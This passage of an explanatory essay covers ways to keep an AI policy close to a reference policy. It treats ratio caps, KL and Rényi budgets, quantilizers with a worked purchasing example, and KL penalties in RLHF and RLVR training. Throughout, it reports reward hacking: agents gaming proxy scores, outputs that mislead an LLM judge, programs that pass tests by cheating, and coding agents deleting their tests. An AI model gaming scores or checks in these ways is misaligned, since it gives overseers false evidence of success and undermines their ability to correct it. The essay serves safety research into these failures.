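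*Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues, 2019) explains the general reason. It bounds the error in a rare event's estimated probability when the true distribution is near, but not identical to, the model that produced the estimate. The error depends on the whole spread of the log ratio, including its occasional very large values, while the KL divergence fixes only the mean. The paper instead uses the Rényi divergences, whose parameter α gives large ratios more weight as it increases. At α = 1 the Rényi divergence is the KL divergence, and as α grows without limit it approaches, in the usual scaling, the logarithm of the largest ratio. Values in between give intermediate protection. At α = 2, a budget of 10 nats limits the probability of ruin to the square root of e¹⁰ × p, which is about 15%.

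All these figures are worst cases. An AI with a 10-nat budget will ruin the company 76% of the time only if its score leads it to use nearly the whole budget on ruinous plans. Vyas and colleagues prove a much tighter bound for the case where the log ratio is nearly the same for almost all of the AI's outputs. Suppose the log ratio averages 10 nats and lies between 9 and 11 for all but one output in a thousand. Then the probability of ruin is at most e¹¹ × p + 0.001, or about 6%. The 0.001 is added because the exceptional outputs could all be ruinous, so this bound can't show that a disaster is rarer than one in a thousand. Relying on the bound also requires checking that the log ratio is this even.

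He and colleagues describe a KL limit as an average-case guarantee and a ratio limit as a worst-case guarantee, which is stronger. They tested both as ways to stop a strong language model from copying books, by holding it close to a weaker model trained only on openly licensed text. At comparable levels of copying, the strong model wrote more fluently with the ratio limit than with the KL limit but got fewer facts right.

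### Total variation

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to any set of actions. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for single actions. (Cohen and colleagues omit the halving, which only doubles the figures.) With a budget of 0.01, the AI can raise the probability of any outcome by at most one percentage point, so the probability of ruin stays at or below about 1%. In theory, this is a tighter limit than either the ratio cap of e¹⁰ or the KL budget of 10 nats provides.

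But Cohen and colleagues prove that an AI that gets the highest proxy score it can within such a budget will increase the probability only of actions that are optimal for the proxy score. If it gave a suboptimal action more probability than the reference does, it could move a little of that probability to an optimal action. Taking probability from the suboptimal action would reduce the distance from the reference, and adding it to the optimal action would increase the distance by no more than the same amount. The move would therefore raise the AI's score without increasing the distance, so the original score can't have been the highest possible within the budget.

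If a single plan has the highest forecast, the purchasing AI will therefore draft as the buyers would 99% of the time and write that plan the other 1%. An extreme search for savings is likely to find a plan whose forecast is badly wrong, and if that plan is ruinous, the company's risk of ruin is 10,000 times what it would be with the buyers drafting. The AI can write this plan even if the buyers never would.

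A smaller budget doesn't solve the problem. Keeping the probability of ruin near one in 10,000 would require a budget of about 0.0001, which would let the AI depart from the buyers' habits in only one draft in 10,000. A ratio cap of 100 gives the same limit on ruin but lets the AI choose all its drafts from the plans that the buyers would rank in their own top hundredth.

The table gives the highest probability of ruin each limit allows, for three levels of risk under the reference policy.

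| Limit on the AI | Reference risk: one in a million | One in a billion | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only actions the reference might take | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Ratio cap of e¹⁰ (about 22,000) | 2.2% | 0.0022% | 0% |
| KL budget of 10 nats | 76% | 52% | 0% |
| Total variation budget of 0.01 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

### A guarantee relative to the reference

A ratio cap limits the AI's risk of causing a harm to a fixed multiple of the reference's risk, so it protects only against harms that the reference causes very rarely. Suppose the buyers pay a small supplier late in 1% of their drafts, and the forecast counts the delay as a saving. A cap of 100 then allows the AI to pay the supplier late every time, as does a KL budget of ln 100, about 4.6 nats.

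The company therefore has to set the cap according to the most common harm it wants to prevent. If it can accept ruin once in 10,000 drafts and the buyers' risk is one in a million, a cap of 100 is low enough. If it also wants late payments in no more than 5% of drafts, the cap has to be five, and the AI can then depart much less from the buyers' habits.

Risk can also vary between situations. The buyers might almost never draft a ruinous plan in an ordinary quarter but do so 1% of the time in a cash crisis. If crises are rare enough, their overall rate could still be one in a million, but a cap of 100 would allow ruin in every crisis. The overall bound of p/q still holds as long as the AI faces crises no more often than the buyers did.

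In copyright, this dependence on the situation is partly deliberate. Vyas and colleagues imagine a user pasting a protected text into the prompt and asking the model to print it. The safe model will comply, so their condition allows the other model to comply too. They consider this reasonable, since a word processor would do the same. But *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy their condition and still enable verbatim copying, so a small distance from a safe model does not by itself rule out the harm the condition was meant to prevent.

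The inequality also applies to good outcomes, so a cap of 100 limits the probability of a brilliant plan just as much as that of a ruinous one, if the buyers would write each once in a million times. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a related result about models that learn from an automatic checker which accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. The checker's verdicts don't show which accepted answers are wrong. If the correct and incorrect ones were swapped, the training record would look the same, but a change that had reduced errors would now reduce correct answers. Limiting how far the model moves from a reference adds no information about correctness, so it can't guarantee fewer errors without also losing correct answers.

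### What the guarantee assumes

Every bound above uses the same h(a) for the AI and for the buyers, which assumes that the world responds to an action in the same way whoever takes it. Prinster and colleagues make this assumption when they treat the environment as stationary, so that a new policy changes only how often each action occurs.

The assumption can fail in ordinary situations. A buyer who drafts a risky plan may watch it closely and cancel the order if a supplier runs into trouble, while nobody watches the AI's plan. Suppliers may also raise their prices once they learn that software writes the orders. In both cases the same plan is more dangerous when the AI writes it, so the buyers' record understates the risk.

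The description of an action also has to include everything that affects the result. If the limit applies only to what to buy and from whom, the AI could keep those choices ordinary while putting something harmful in the covering letter. Its plan and the buyers' plan would then count as the same action even though their effects differ.

The other main assumption is that someone knows the reference's own risk. A risk as low as one in a million is very hard to establish. Suppose the buyers have drafted 1,000 plans and never ruined the company. At the usual 95% confidence level, that record is compatible with a ruin rate of up to about 0.3%. A cap of 100 would then limit the AI's ruin rate only to about 30%. To support a figure of one in a million from the record alone, the company would need about three million drafts without a ruin. Birrell and colleagues illustrate the problem with the failure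 times of 124 lithium-ion batteries, which include very few unusually early or late failures. A curve fitted to such data can describe typical batteries well but be badly wrong about the rare ones.

Prinster and colleagues choose the cap from data, so they don't have to assume a figure. They run the safe policy and record each action and whether it violated a constraint. They then estimate a new policy's risk by weighting each recorded violation by the new policy's probability of taking that action divided by the safe policy's. The user sets an acceptable rate of violations, and the algorithm finds the loosest cap that meets it.

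The algorithm from Prinster and colleagues starts from the safe policy, loosens the cap step by step, and accepts a cap only if it and every stricter one tried met the target, with an added margin for error. Simply taking the loosest cap that looks safe would favour caps whose risk happened to look lower in the data than it is. Prinster and colleagues prove that the algorithm's final policy keeps the expected rate of violations within the user's limit, even with a finite amount of data.

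Reweighting the records works well for violations common enough to appear in them, such as false claims in answers to medical questions. A record of ordinary length would contain no one-in-a-million disasters, so for the worst disasters p has to come from another argument that the reference is safe. The bounds also cover only a single choice, and they require the reference's exact probabilities, whereas a learned imitation of the buyers would give only approximate ones.

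## Quantilizers: choosing at random from the reference's best actions

A ratio cap limits how often an AI may take each action, but many policies satisfy the same cap. The company's AI could meet a cap of ten by drafting exactly as the buyers do, which would be safe but save nothing extra. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is the policy that has the highest average proxy score the cap allows.

### The algorithm

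A quantilizer needs a reference policy, a proxy score and a fraction q between 0 and 1. It chooses an action in three steps:

1. Rank all the actions the reference policy might take by proxy score.
2. Go down the list from the top, adding up the actions' probabilities under the reference policy, and stop when the total reaches q. Discard everything below that point.
3. Pick one of the remaining actions at random, in the same proportions as the reference policy.

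The fraction refers to probability, not to the number of actions. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 keeps the best-scoring plans that together make up a tenth of what the buyers actually write. If it kept the top tenth of a list of all possible plans, that tenth might consist entirely of strange plans, because the buyers could in principle write millions of them.

Suppose the buyers choose among six plans. The table gives the rounded probability of each plan for three values of q.

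| Plan | Forecast saving | q = 1 (the buyers) | q = 0.1 | q near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy no spare parts | 30% | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 100% |
| Pool orders with another firm | 8% | 2% | 20% | 0% |
| Change the packaging supplier | 5% | 5% | 50% | 0% |
| Renegotiate freight | 3% | 13% | 30% | 0% |
| Order in larger batches | 2% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Renew the existing contracts | 1% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
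| Average forecast | | 1.9% | 5.0% | 30% |

The plan with no spare parts has the highest forecast and would ruin the company. At q = 0.1, the top three plans make up about 7% of the buyers' drafts, so the quantilizer takes the remaining 3% from the freight plan's probability. It then multiplies each probability it has kept by ten. The average forecast rises from 1.9% to 5.0%, and the chance of ruin rises from one in a million to ten in a million.

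At q = 1 the quantilizer keeps every action, so it imitates the buyers. When q is one in a million or less, only the ruinous plan is left, and the quantilizer acts as an ordinary optimiser that picks the highest-scoring action the reference might ever take.

MIRI gives the example of an AI that is asked to cure cancer and could lower cancer rates by making some other terminal illness more common. An optimiser scored only on cancer rates might choose this plan, but a quantilizer is unlikely to if the reference policy almost never would.

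The same reasoning applies to building other AIs. An agent that accepts any good-enough plan might build an optimiser, since an optimiser would easily do well enough. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this if such delegation is very unlikely under its reference policy. *Embedded Agency* gives a less optimistic assessment, because a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds a new agent. Its only protection is a reference policy that almost never delegates in this way.

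### Why no other strategy guarantees more

Each action a has a proxy score s(a) and a hidden cost c(a), which is all the harm the score omits. Its true value is s(a) − c(a). Nobody knows c, but we assume that it is never negative and that it averages at most k under the reference policy. Carey justifies this assumption by comparing the designers to a teacher, who may leave something out of the instructions but must then demonstrate it. For example, the buyers might forget to tell the AI to keep spare parts in stock, but nearly all their own plans include doing so.

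Suppose that an adversary knows the AI's policy and chooses the hidden costs to do as much damage as possible within that limit. Taylor proved that the policy with the best guaranteed value against this adversary is a quantilizer, for some q. Carey restates the theorem and proves it roughly as follows.

Take any policy π, let ρ be the reference policy, and call the largest ratio between their probabilities 1/q. The ratio cap then limits the AI's average hidden cost to k/q. The adversary can reach this limit by putting all the cost on the action a* where the ratio is largest:

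c(a*) = k/ρ(a*), and c(a) = 0 for every other action

The reference policy's average cost is ρ(a*) × k/ρ(a*) = k, which the rules allow. The AI's is π(a*) × k/ρ(a*) = k/q. So the most that π can guarantee is

Σₐ π(a) s(a) − k/q

Two policies with the same largest ratio lose the same amount to the adversary, so the one with the higher average score is better. A quantilizer gets the highest average possible under a cap of 1/q on that ratio. It gives the top-scoring action as much probability as the cap allows, which is ρ(a)/q, then does the same for the next action, and continues until the probabilities add up to 1. The proof can ignore policies that sometimes take actions the reference never takes, since they have no guarantee.

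The proof also shows why a quantilizer chooses at random. Suppose the buyers' hidden costs average at most 0.1% of spending. An AI that always changed the packaging supplier would have a forecast saving of 5%, about the same as the quantilizer with q = 0.1. But the buyers choose that plan only one time in 20, so the adversary could give it a hidden cost of 2%, and the AI could guarantee a saving of only 3%. The quantilizer spreads its choices over four plans and chooses none of them more than ten times as often as the buyers do, so its hidden costs average at most 1% and it guarantees a saving of 4%.

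This is a problem for methods that score each action partly on the proxy and partly on its resemblance to the demonstrations, then take the action with the highest total. They still choose a single action, and if the range of actions is continuous, that action has zero probability under the reference, so the possible loss has no limit. Carey wrote in 2019 that, as far as he knew, all published algorithms for combining imitation with optimisation used a weighted sum of the two.

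Planning for an adversary makes sense even when the forecast's errors are accidental, because a search for high forecasts finds those errors much as an adversary would. *Embedded Agency* considers correcting the score instead, using a Bayesian estimate that combines each forecast with prior beliefs about how wrong forecasts tend to be. This works if the prior beliefs are accurate for very unusual plans, which is hard to ensure when the search has picked those plans because they look good under the same beliefs. A quantilizer doesn't need to estimate the forecast error for any particular plan.

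A designer who knows more about the errors can sometimes do better than a quantilizer. If the company knew that forecasts above 10% were nearly always wrong, the AI could discard the plans at the top of the list as well as those at the bottom. It could then pool orders every time, saving 8% with no risk of ruin.

### Choosing q

Under the rule in *Embedded Agency*, the fraction q is the reference's average error divided by the largest average error the designers will accept. If the buyers' hidden costs average 0.1% of spending and the company can tolerate 1%, q should be 0.1.

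The company could also choose the q with the highest guarantee. Lowering q discards the worst-scoring plans, which raises the average forecast, but it also raises k/q. The guarantee improves as long as the discarded plans have forecasts below it. With hidden costs of 0.1%, the best q is about 0.07. The AI then drops the freight plan, keeps the packaging plan, and guarantees a saving of 4.4%. If the buyers' hidden costs could average 0.9% or more, no quantilizer would guarantee more than imitation does.

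Both methods require knowing k, and *Embedded Agency* asks how anyone would estimate it. A company that can't estimate k may be tempted to lower q gradually and watch the results. *Embedded Agency* warns that this will seem to improve performance "until (possibly sudden) failure". The next table shows how that could happen with the six purchasing plans if the ruinous plan loses ten times the company's annual spending and the others save exactly as much as forecast.

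| q | Chance of ruin per draft | Average forecast saving | Average real saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.001% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 8.0% | 7.0% |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 8.2% | −2.1% |
| 0.00001 | 10% | 10.2% | −93% |
| 0.000001 | 100% | 30% | −1,000% |

As q falls to 0.02, the quantilizer drops mediocre plans and the real average rises. Below 0.02, only the pooled orders and the ruinous plan remain. The ruinous plan has the higher forecast, so lowering q further removes pooled orders and makes ruin more likely.

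The company would probably not notice the turning point. With four drafts a year and q = 0.001, ruin would occur once every 250 years on average, and until then the company would see savings of 8%. Even at q = 0.0001, where the AI loses money on average, it could easily run for ten years without a problem.

An online introduction, *Explained simply quantilizers*, argues that a quantilizer has a tiny chance of doing something extreme, because it picks from many mild actions and very few extreme ones. In this example, the claim is true at q = 0.1 but not at q = 0.00001, where one draft in ten is ruinous.

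Other ways of selecting by proxy score can have the same kind of peak. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies methods, including best-of-n, that shift probability steadily towards higher-scoring outputs as the designer raises one setting. It gives conditions under which raising the setting makes the true reward rise and then fall, and conditions under which the reward falls and then rises. But designers have to measure the true reward to find a peak by experiment. The company can measure ordinary savings this way, but not a risk of one in a million.

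In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt and colleagues analysed a quantilizing agent whose designers fix its threshold in advance. It would be convenient if the agent could find the right threshold itself, but they left open when an agent could adapt it as it gained experience.

The online essay *Quantilizers and Generative Models* takes a language model as the reference policy and expresses doubt that quantilizing adds much to it. It argues that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model to the extent that it is more powerful. As q falls, the output is more likely to be modelled on exceptionally able people, but also on something that isn't human, such as a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist. A reader replies that quantilizers were meant to be safer than an optimiser with no such reference, not to make a language model safer.

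The purchasing example fits both views. At q = 0.1, the AI is ten times as likely to ruin the company as the buyers are, but 100,000 times less likely than an optimiser. Whether the extra risk is worth taking depends on how much the company gains. Going from q = 1 to q = 0.1 raises savings by about three percentage points, because the buyers fairly often write plans that are much better than their average.

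Taylor also proposed a variant called targeted-impact quantilization, which requires low impact only within a chosen domain. According to MIRI, it might bring more of the benefits of optimisation without a proportional increase in cost. The essay's author could not see how the variant differed from the ordinary algorithm and asked readers to explain it.

### When the score also omits benefits

The optimality theorem assumes that every effect the score omits is harmful. Carey considers the case where some of these hidden effects are good. He still assumes that the reference's hidden effects are, on average, no worse than a loss of k, and finds that the best strategy depends on how large the hidden effects of a single action can be.

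A quantilizer still gives the best guarantee if hidden benefits have an upper limit, even if hidden costs have none. Taylor's theorem allows any single action to be arbitrarily costly, as long as the reference takes it so rarely that its average cost stays low. One comment on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* mistakenly says that the guarantee disappears if an action's hidden cost can be arbitrarily large.

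The answer changes if hidden costs have a limit and hidden benefits don't. Suppose insurance limits the hidden cost of any purchasing plan, even one with no spare parts, to 3% of spending. An optimiser then guarantees 30% − 3% = 27%. If the limit were 30%, the optimiser would guarantee nothing, and imitating the buyers would be better, guaranteeing 1.9% − 0.1% = 1.8%. Carey proves that no other strategy can guarantee more than the better of optimising and imitating.

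A quantilizer does poorly in this case because of the plans it discards. At q = 0.1 it never renews the existing contracts, so the adversary can give that plan a large hidden benefit, perhaps the goodwill of old suppliers. That benefit offsets a lot of hidden cost in the buyers' average, which lets the adversary attach the full 3% cost to every plan the quantilizer does use. The quantilizer then faces the same hidden cost as the optimiser, but its average forecast is only 5%, so it guarantees 2%, slightly more than imitation does. Carey words his theorem as if any mixture did at least as badly as both pure strategies, but his proof shows only that a mixture can't beat the better one.

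If hidden costs and hidden benefits are both unlimited, only exact imitation of the reference has a guarantee. Any other policy takes at least one action more often than the reference does and another less often. The adversary can give the first action a hidden cost and the second a hidden benefit that cancels it in the reference's average. The two don't cancel in the AI's average, so the adversary can make the AI's loss arbitrarily large by scaling both up.

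So a quantilizer works best on tasks where an action can do only a limited amount of unmeasured good. Drafting a purchasing plan is probably one of them. An AI that acts freely in the world for years is a harder case, since its ordinary actions could have huge unplanned effects, good or bad. According to MIRI, Taylor herself found a related weakness, which is that quantilizers behave poorly when the reference's ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. They also do badly in repeated games, where the agent makes many choices in a row.

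### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers in 2019 on three small simulated tasks. In each one, the agent received recordings of people doing the task and a proxy score that differed from the true goal.

In Mountain Car, a car sits in a valley between two hills and has to reach a finish line as quickly as possible, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right at each moment. In Hopper, a simulated robot has to move forward without falling, but the proxy rewards it for leaning forward at the ankle. In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's score, and the true goal is that score minus a penalty for keeping the ball trapped between two bumpers, where it can bounce and earn points indefinitely. There were 901 demonstrations for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball.

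To build each quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy score, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to imitate them. An "action" here was a whole way of playing the game. He compared the quantilizers with a network trained on all the demonstrations and with an agent trained by reinforcement learning to maximise the proxy. He describes using values of q from 0.125 to 0.5, but his graph of results includes 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. The results below use the graph's values.

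The optimisers hacked the proxy in all three tasks, earning high proxy scores but low true scores. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers earned higher true scores than the optimisers in every task.

Imitation was harder to beat. The only quantilizer that did substantially better than the network that imitated every demonstration was the one with q = 0.01 in Hopper. Larger values of q made little difference there, and in Mountain Car and Video Pinball the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore too favourable.

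The results also did not follow the theory. The quantilizer's guarantee requires an upper limit on the hidden part of the reward, and only Video Pinball had one, because trapping the ball could only lower the true score. Yet quantilizing worked best in Hopper. One likely reason is that the proxy in Hopper was informative within the range of human play. People who leaned further forward also tended to do better, so the demonstrations with the highest proxy scores were better examples to copy.

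According to Carey, a real quantilizer can fall short of the theoretical one because it has only a sample of the reference's behaviour, and because the trained network copies the selected part of that sample imperfectly. Both problems get worse as q falls, since the network has less to learn from. At q = 0.01, the Hopper network had about 38 demonstrations to imitate, the Mountain Car network about nine, and the Video Pinball network about four.

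## Penalising divergence from the reference during training

A shortage of demonstrations limited Carey's quantilizers. Developers of language models avoid this problem by penalising divergence in the training objective. They adjust a model in small steps to raise its score, after subtracting a penalty for its KL divergence from the reference policy, which is the model they started with.

### The objective and its solution

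Training looks for the policy π with the highest value of

Σₐ π(a) s(a) − β KL(π‖ρ)

Here a is one complete output, s(a) is its proxy score, ρ is the starting model, and β is the penalty per nat of divergence. Summing the divergence over every possible text is infeasible, so the training software estimates it. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual method, which is to sample outputs from the model in training and average each output's log probability under that model minus its log probability under the reference.

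The objective has an exact solution. Multiply each output's reference probability by exp(s(a)/β), then divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1:

π\*(a) = ρ(a) exp(s(a)/β) / Z, where Z = Σₐ ρ(a) exp(s(a)/β)

To check this, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives s(a) = β ln(π\*(a)/ρ(a)) + β ln Z. Putting this in place of the score turns the objective into

β ln Z − β KL(π‖π\*)

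The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy.

Suppose a model answers a question honestly 99.9% of the time, for a score of 1. The other 0.1% of the time it produces an exploit, an answer that gets a score of 2 through a flaw in the scoring software. The exploit scores one point more, so the solution multiplies the odds of the exploit relative to the honest answer by e^(1/β).

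| β | Odds multiplied by | Exploit's share after training | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.7% | 0.01 nats |
| 0.2 | 148 | 13% | 0.51 nats |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 96% | 6.4 nats |

As β falls, the exploit's share of answers rises sharply within a narrow range, passing one half at a β of about 0.145. If the starting model produced the exploit once in a million answers instead of once in a thousand, that threshold would fall only to about 0.072, so halving β would cancel the thousandfold improvement in the reference.

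The formula also implies that a KL penalty leads to a ratio cap if the scores have fixed limits and training reaches the exact solution. Z is at least exp(s/β), where s is the lowest possible score, so no output can become more than exp((highest score − lowest score)/β) times as likely as under the reference. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) gives the case where the score is 1 for a correct output and 0 otherwise, which makes the cap e^(1/β). Under these conditions, the penalty gives stronger protection than a KL budget does in general.

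### Outputs with equal scores

Two outputs with the same score have their probabilities multiplied by the same factor, so they keep the proportions they had under the reference. This matters most for tasks where software can check the answer, for example by running a program against tests, because every answer that passes usually gets the same score. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

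*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes the exact solution as a filter. It raises the total probability of the answers that pass but doesn't change the mix among them. Suppose a model passes a coding test 1% of the time, and one in ten of the passing programs cheats. With β = 0.2, the solution passes 60% of the time, and one in ten of the passing programs still cheats. The share of all programs that pass by cheating therefore rises from 0.1% to 6%, although training didn't favour cheating over passing honestly.

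Real training departs from this solution because it adjusts parameters that the model uses for every problem. Li and colleagues studied the effect in a network that learned to multiply single digits and was small enough to track exactly. For each of 64 problems, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. Averaged over the problems, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, and the filter would have left that figure unchanged.

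They then trained the network with no KL penalty. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, the figure fell to 2.5%, because the network learned from the other 63 problems to avoid that answer. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the figure ended at 16% on average, but individual runs ranged from 2% to 56%. With triple the learning rate, the share of wrong answers rose in all ten runs, by 60 percentage points on average. So a shortcut that works on almost every problem, such as exiting a test program early, may spread faster than the formula predicts.

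A KL penalty adds no information about which accepted answers are wrong, so Moya and colleagues propose auditing a sample of the accepted answers and using the results to correct the training steps. In their experiments, this reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers, even though they audited only part of the output.

### True reward against proxy reward

For the many tasks that have no automatic check, developers train a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of outputs and then scores new ones. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard early measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments were too expensive to collect at every step, so they used a large reward model instead. They treated its scores as the true reward and trained smaller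 reward models on its choices to serve as the proxy.

As training moved the language model away from its starting point, the proxy reward kept rising, while the true reward rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the true reward with

true reward = d (a − b ln d)

where a and b depend on the reward model and its data. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). More comparisons between outputs gave a higher true reward and less decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the same formula fits methods that train on people's choices directly, without a reward model.

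Gao and colleagues also varied the widely used KL penalty. Whatever the penalty, the true reward depended only on how far the model had moved from the reference. A penalty made the model settle closer to the reference, as stopping the training early would have done. At the same distance, it raised the proxy reward but did not measurably raise the true reward. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings, but they left the penalty out of all their other experiments.

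If the penalty works mainly as a way of stopping in time, designers need to know where to stop. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the stopping point to the amount of preference data. They model the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and prove that

gain in true reward ≤ σ √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

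where K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, a larger budget can't raise this limit and leaves more room to exploit errors in the reward model. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data, and ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward, much smaller models as proxies, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. But it describes average quality, and a normal distribution leaves out the rare, enormous losses that worry designers most.

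### Resetting the reference and other alternatives

A fixed reference holds the model back even after it has improved. One remedy is a reference reset, in which the designers periodically replace the reference with the current model and continue training. Ackermann and colleagues tested this in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They had models summarise Reddit posts and used a large reward model to measure how often each model's summaries beat the dataset's reference summaries.

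| Model | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resetting the reference lets the trained model move further from the original. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(s/β) again, so the exact solution after i rounds matches that of one round with a penalty of β/i. In the example of the honest answer and the exploit, five rounds at β = 0.5 would raise the exploit's probability from 0.1% to 96%, even though each round looks cautious on its own.

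But Ackermann and colleagues also tried lower values of β with a fixed reference, and none matched the resets, so a weaker penalty doesn't explain the gains. They argue that the resets help because long training between them moves the model to a flat region, where small changes to its parameters hardly affect the score. In their view, a sharp peak in the score is more likely to be an error in the reward model than a real difference in quality.

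They then dropped the KL penalty and penalised sharpness directly, using the size of the gradient, which measures how steeply the score changes as the parameters change. The next table shows accuracy on school mathematics problems for two sizes of Qwen 2.5. During training, either a fixed rule or a small language model acting as judge scored the answers.

| Training | Rule, 0.5 billion | Rule, 1.5 billion | Judge, 0.5 billion | Judge, 1.5 billion |
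|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty helped when the score was easy to exploit. When a judge gave the score and there was no penalty, the larger model ended up far worse than it began. During the smaller model's training, Ackermann and colleagues saw answers full of brackets and invented web-page tags, which misled the judge. When a fixed rule gave the score, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by eight percentage points and made almost no difference to the larger model's.

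The gradient penalty did best in all four columns. But it doesn't limit how far the model moves from the reference, so none of the bounds on rare outcomes apply to it. Ackermann and colleagues also note that it could favour a wrong answer if the reward model overrates a broad, flat region around that answer. Their largest model had only three billion parameters.

A compromise is to apply the KL penalty only where the score looks doubtful. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) did this in *GARDO* for image generators, which can learn to draw legible words on ugly, noisy pictures if they are scored only on the words. Their method compares each image's main score with its scores from two other reward models, and penalises the images whose main score is unusually high relative to the others. They found that penalising about 10% of the images was enough to prevent reward hacking. The method also resets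 the reference from time to time, which loosens the tie to the original model in the same way as before.

### What developers do now

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024, when RLHF was the usual training method, that all the leading language models were trained with a KL penalty. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still use the penalty as of 2026, and it is the most popular form of regularisation.

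Practice in RLVR is more divided. Ackermann and colleagues report that recent work has generally removed the penalty to let models move further from their starting point. They cite GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples, but note that Kimi's developers kept the penalty to stabilise training. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) sets β to zero, on the grounds that the penalty can do harm when the reward is exact. Li and colleagues describe the KL term in RLVR as often small or absent, while *Sparsity Curse* (2026) describes it as commonly added.

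The case for removing the penalty is that it discourages correct answers that the starting model rarely gives. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) tested this on problems that models failed to learn even when they sometimes produced a correct solution. Removing the penalty did not make those problems learnable, so the low probability that the starting model gave to correct answers was not the main obstacle.

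*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) gives evidence for keeping a KL penalty. In controlled tests where the model earned a reward only at the end of a task, removing the penalty made a standard training algorithm collapse, with errors increasing as training went on. But the penalty measured distance from a recent copy of the model, not from a trusted starting point. This kind of penalty makes each training step smaller without limiting how far the model can move over many steps.

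KL penalties are most common when a learned reward model scores the outputs, and are often omitted when software checks the answers. Yet the policy that exactly maximises the penalised score is safest with a pass-or-fail check, because scores of 0 and 1 guarantee that it makes no output more than e^(1/β) times as likely as the reference policy does, where β is the penalty's weight. Developers who drop the penalty lose that cap and rely on the check being hard to fool, which can be risky because coding agents sometimes delete their tests.

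### When scoring errors have heavy tails

If a reward model's scores have no upper limit, the exact solution may not exist. When very high scores are common enough under the reference policy, the sum Z is infinite at every β, and every policy has another that does better on the penalised objective.

Scores have a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when scores have a heavy tail, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average score while keeping its KL divergence from the reference arbitrarily close to zero.

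The proof moves a little probability to extreme scores. Suppose that under the reference policy, the score exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1, which is a power law with an average score of 1.5. For a high threshold t, a new policy scores above t with probability 1/√t. It keeps the reference's relative probabilities among the outputs above t and among those below.

| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding t under the reference | Under the new policy | Average score | KL divergence |
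|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | one in a million | 10% | 16 | 1.06 nats |
| 10,000 | one in a trillion | 1% | 150 | 0.22 nats |
| 1,000,000 | one in 10¹⁸ | 0.1% | 1,500 | 0.034 nats |
| 100,000,000 | one in 10²⁴ | 0.01% | 15,000 | 0.0045 nats |

The average score rises tenfold from row to row while the divergence falls towards zero. In the last row, outputs scoring above t are 10²⁰ times as likely as under the reference. The logarithm of that ratio is only 46, and it applies to just one output in 10,000, so it adds 0.0046 nats to the divergence. These outputs score 1.5t on average, which more than makes up for their rarity. With an exponential tail, the logarithm of the ratio would grow in proportion to t, so the divergence could not fall towards zero as the average score rose.

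If the extreme scores come from errors, the true value hardly changes, because 99.99% of the outputs are what the reference would have produced. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for this outcome, in which the proxy score grows without limit but the policy is no more useful than the reference.

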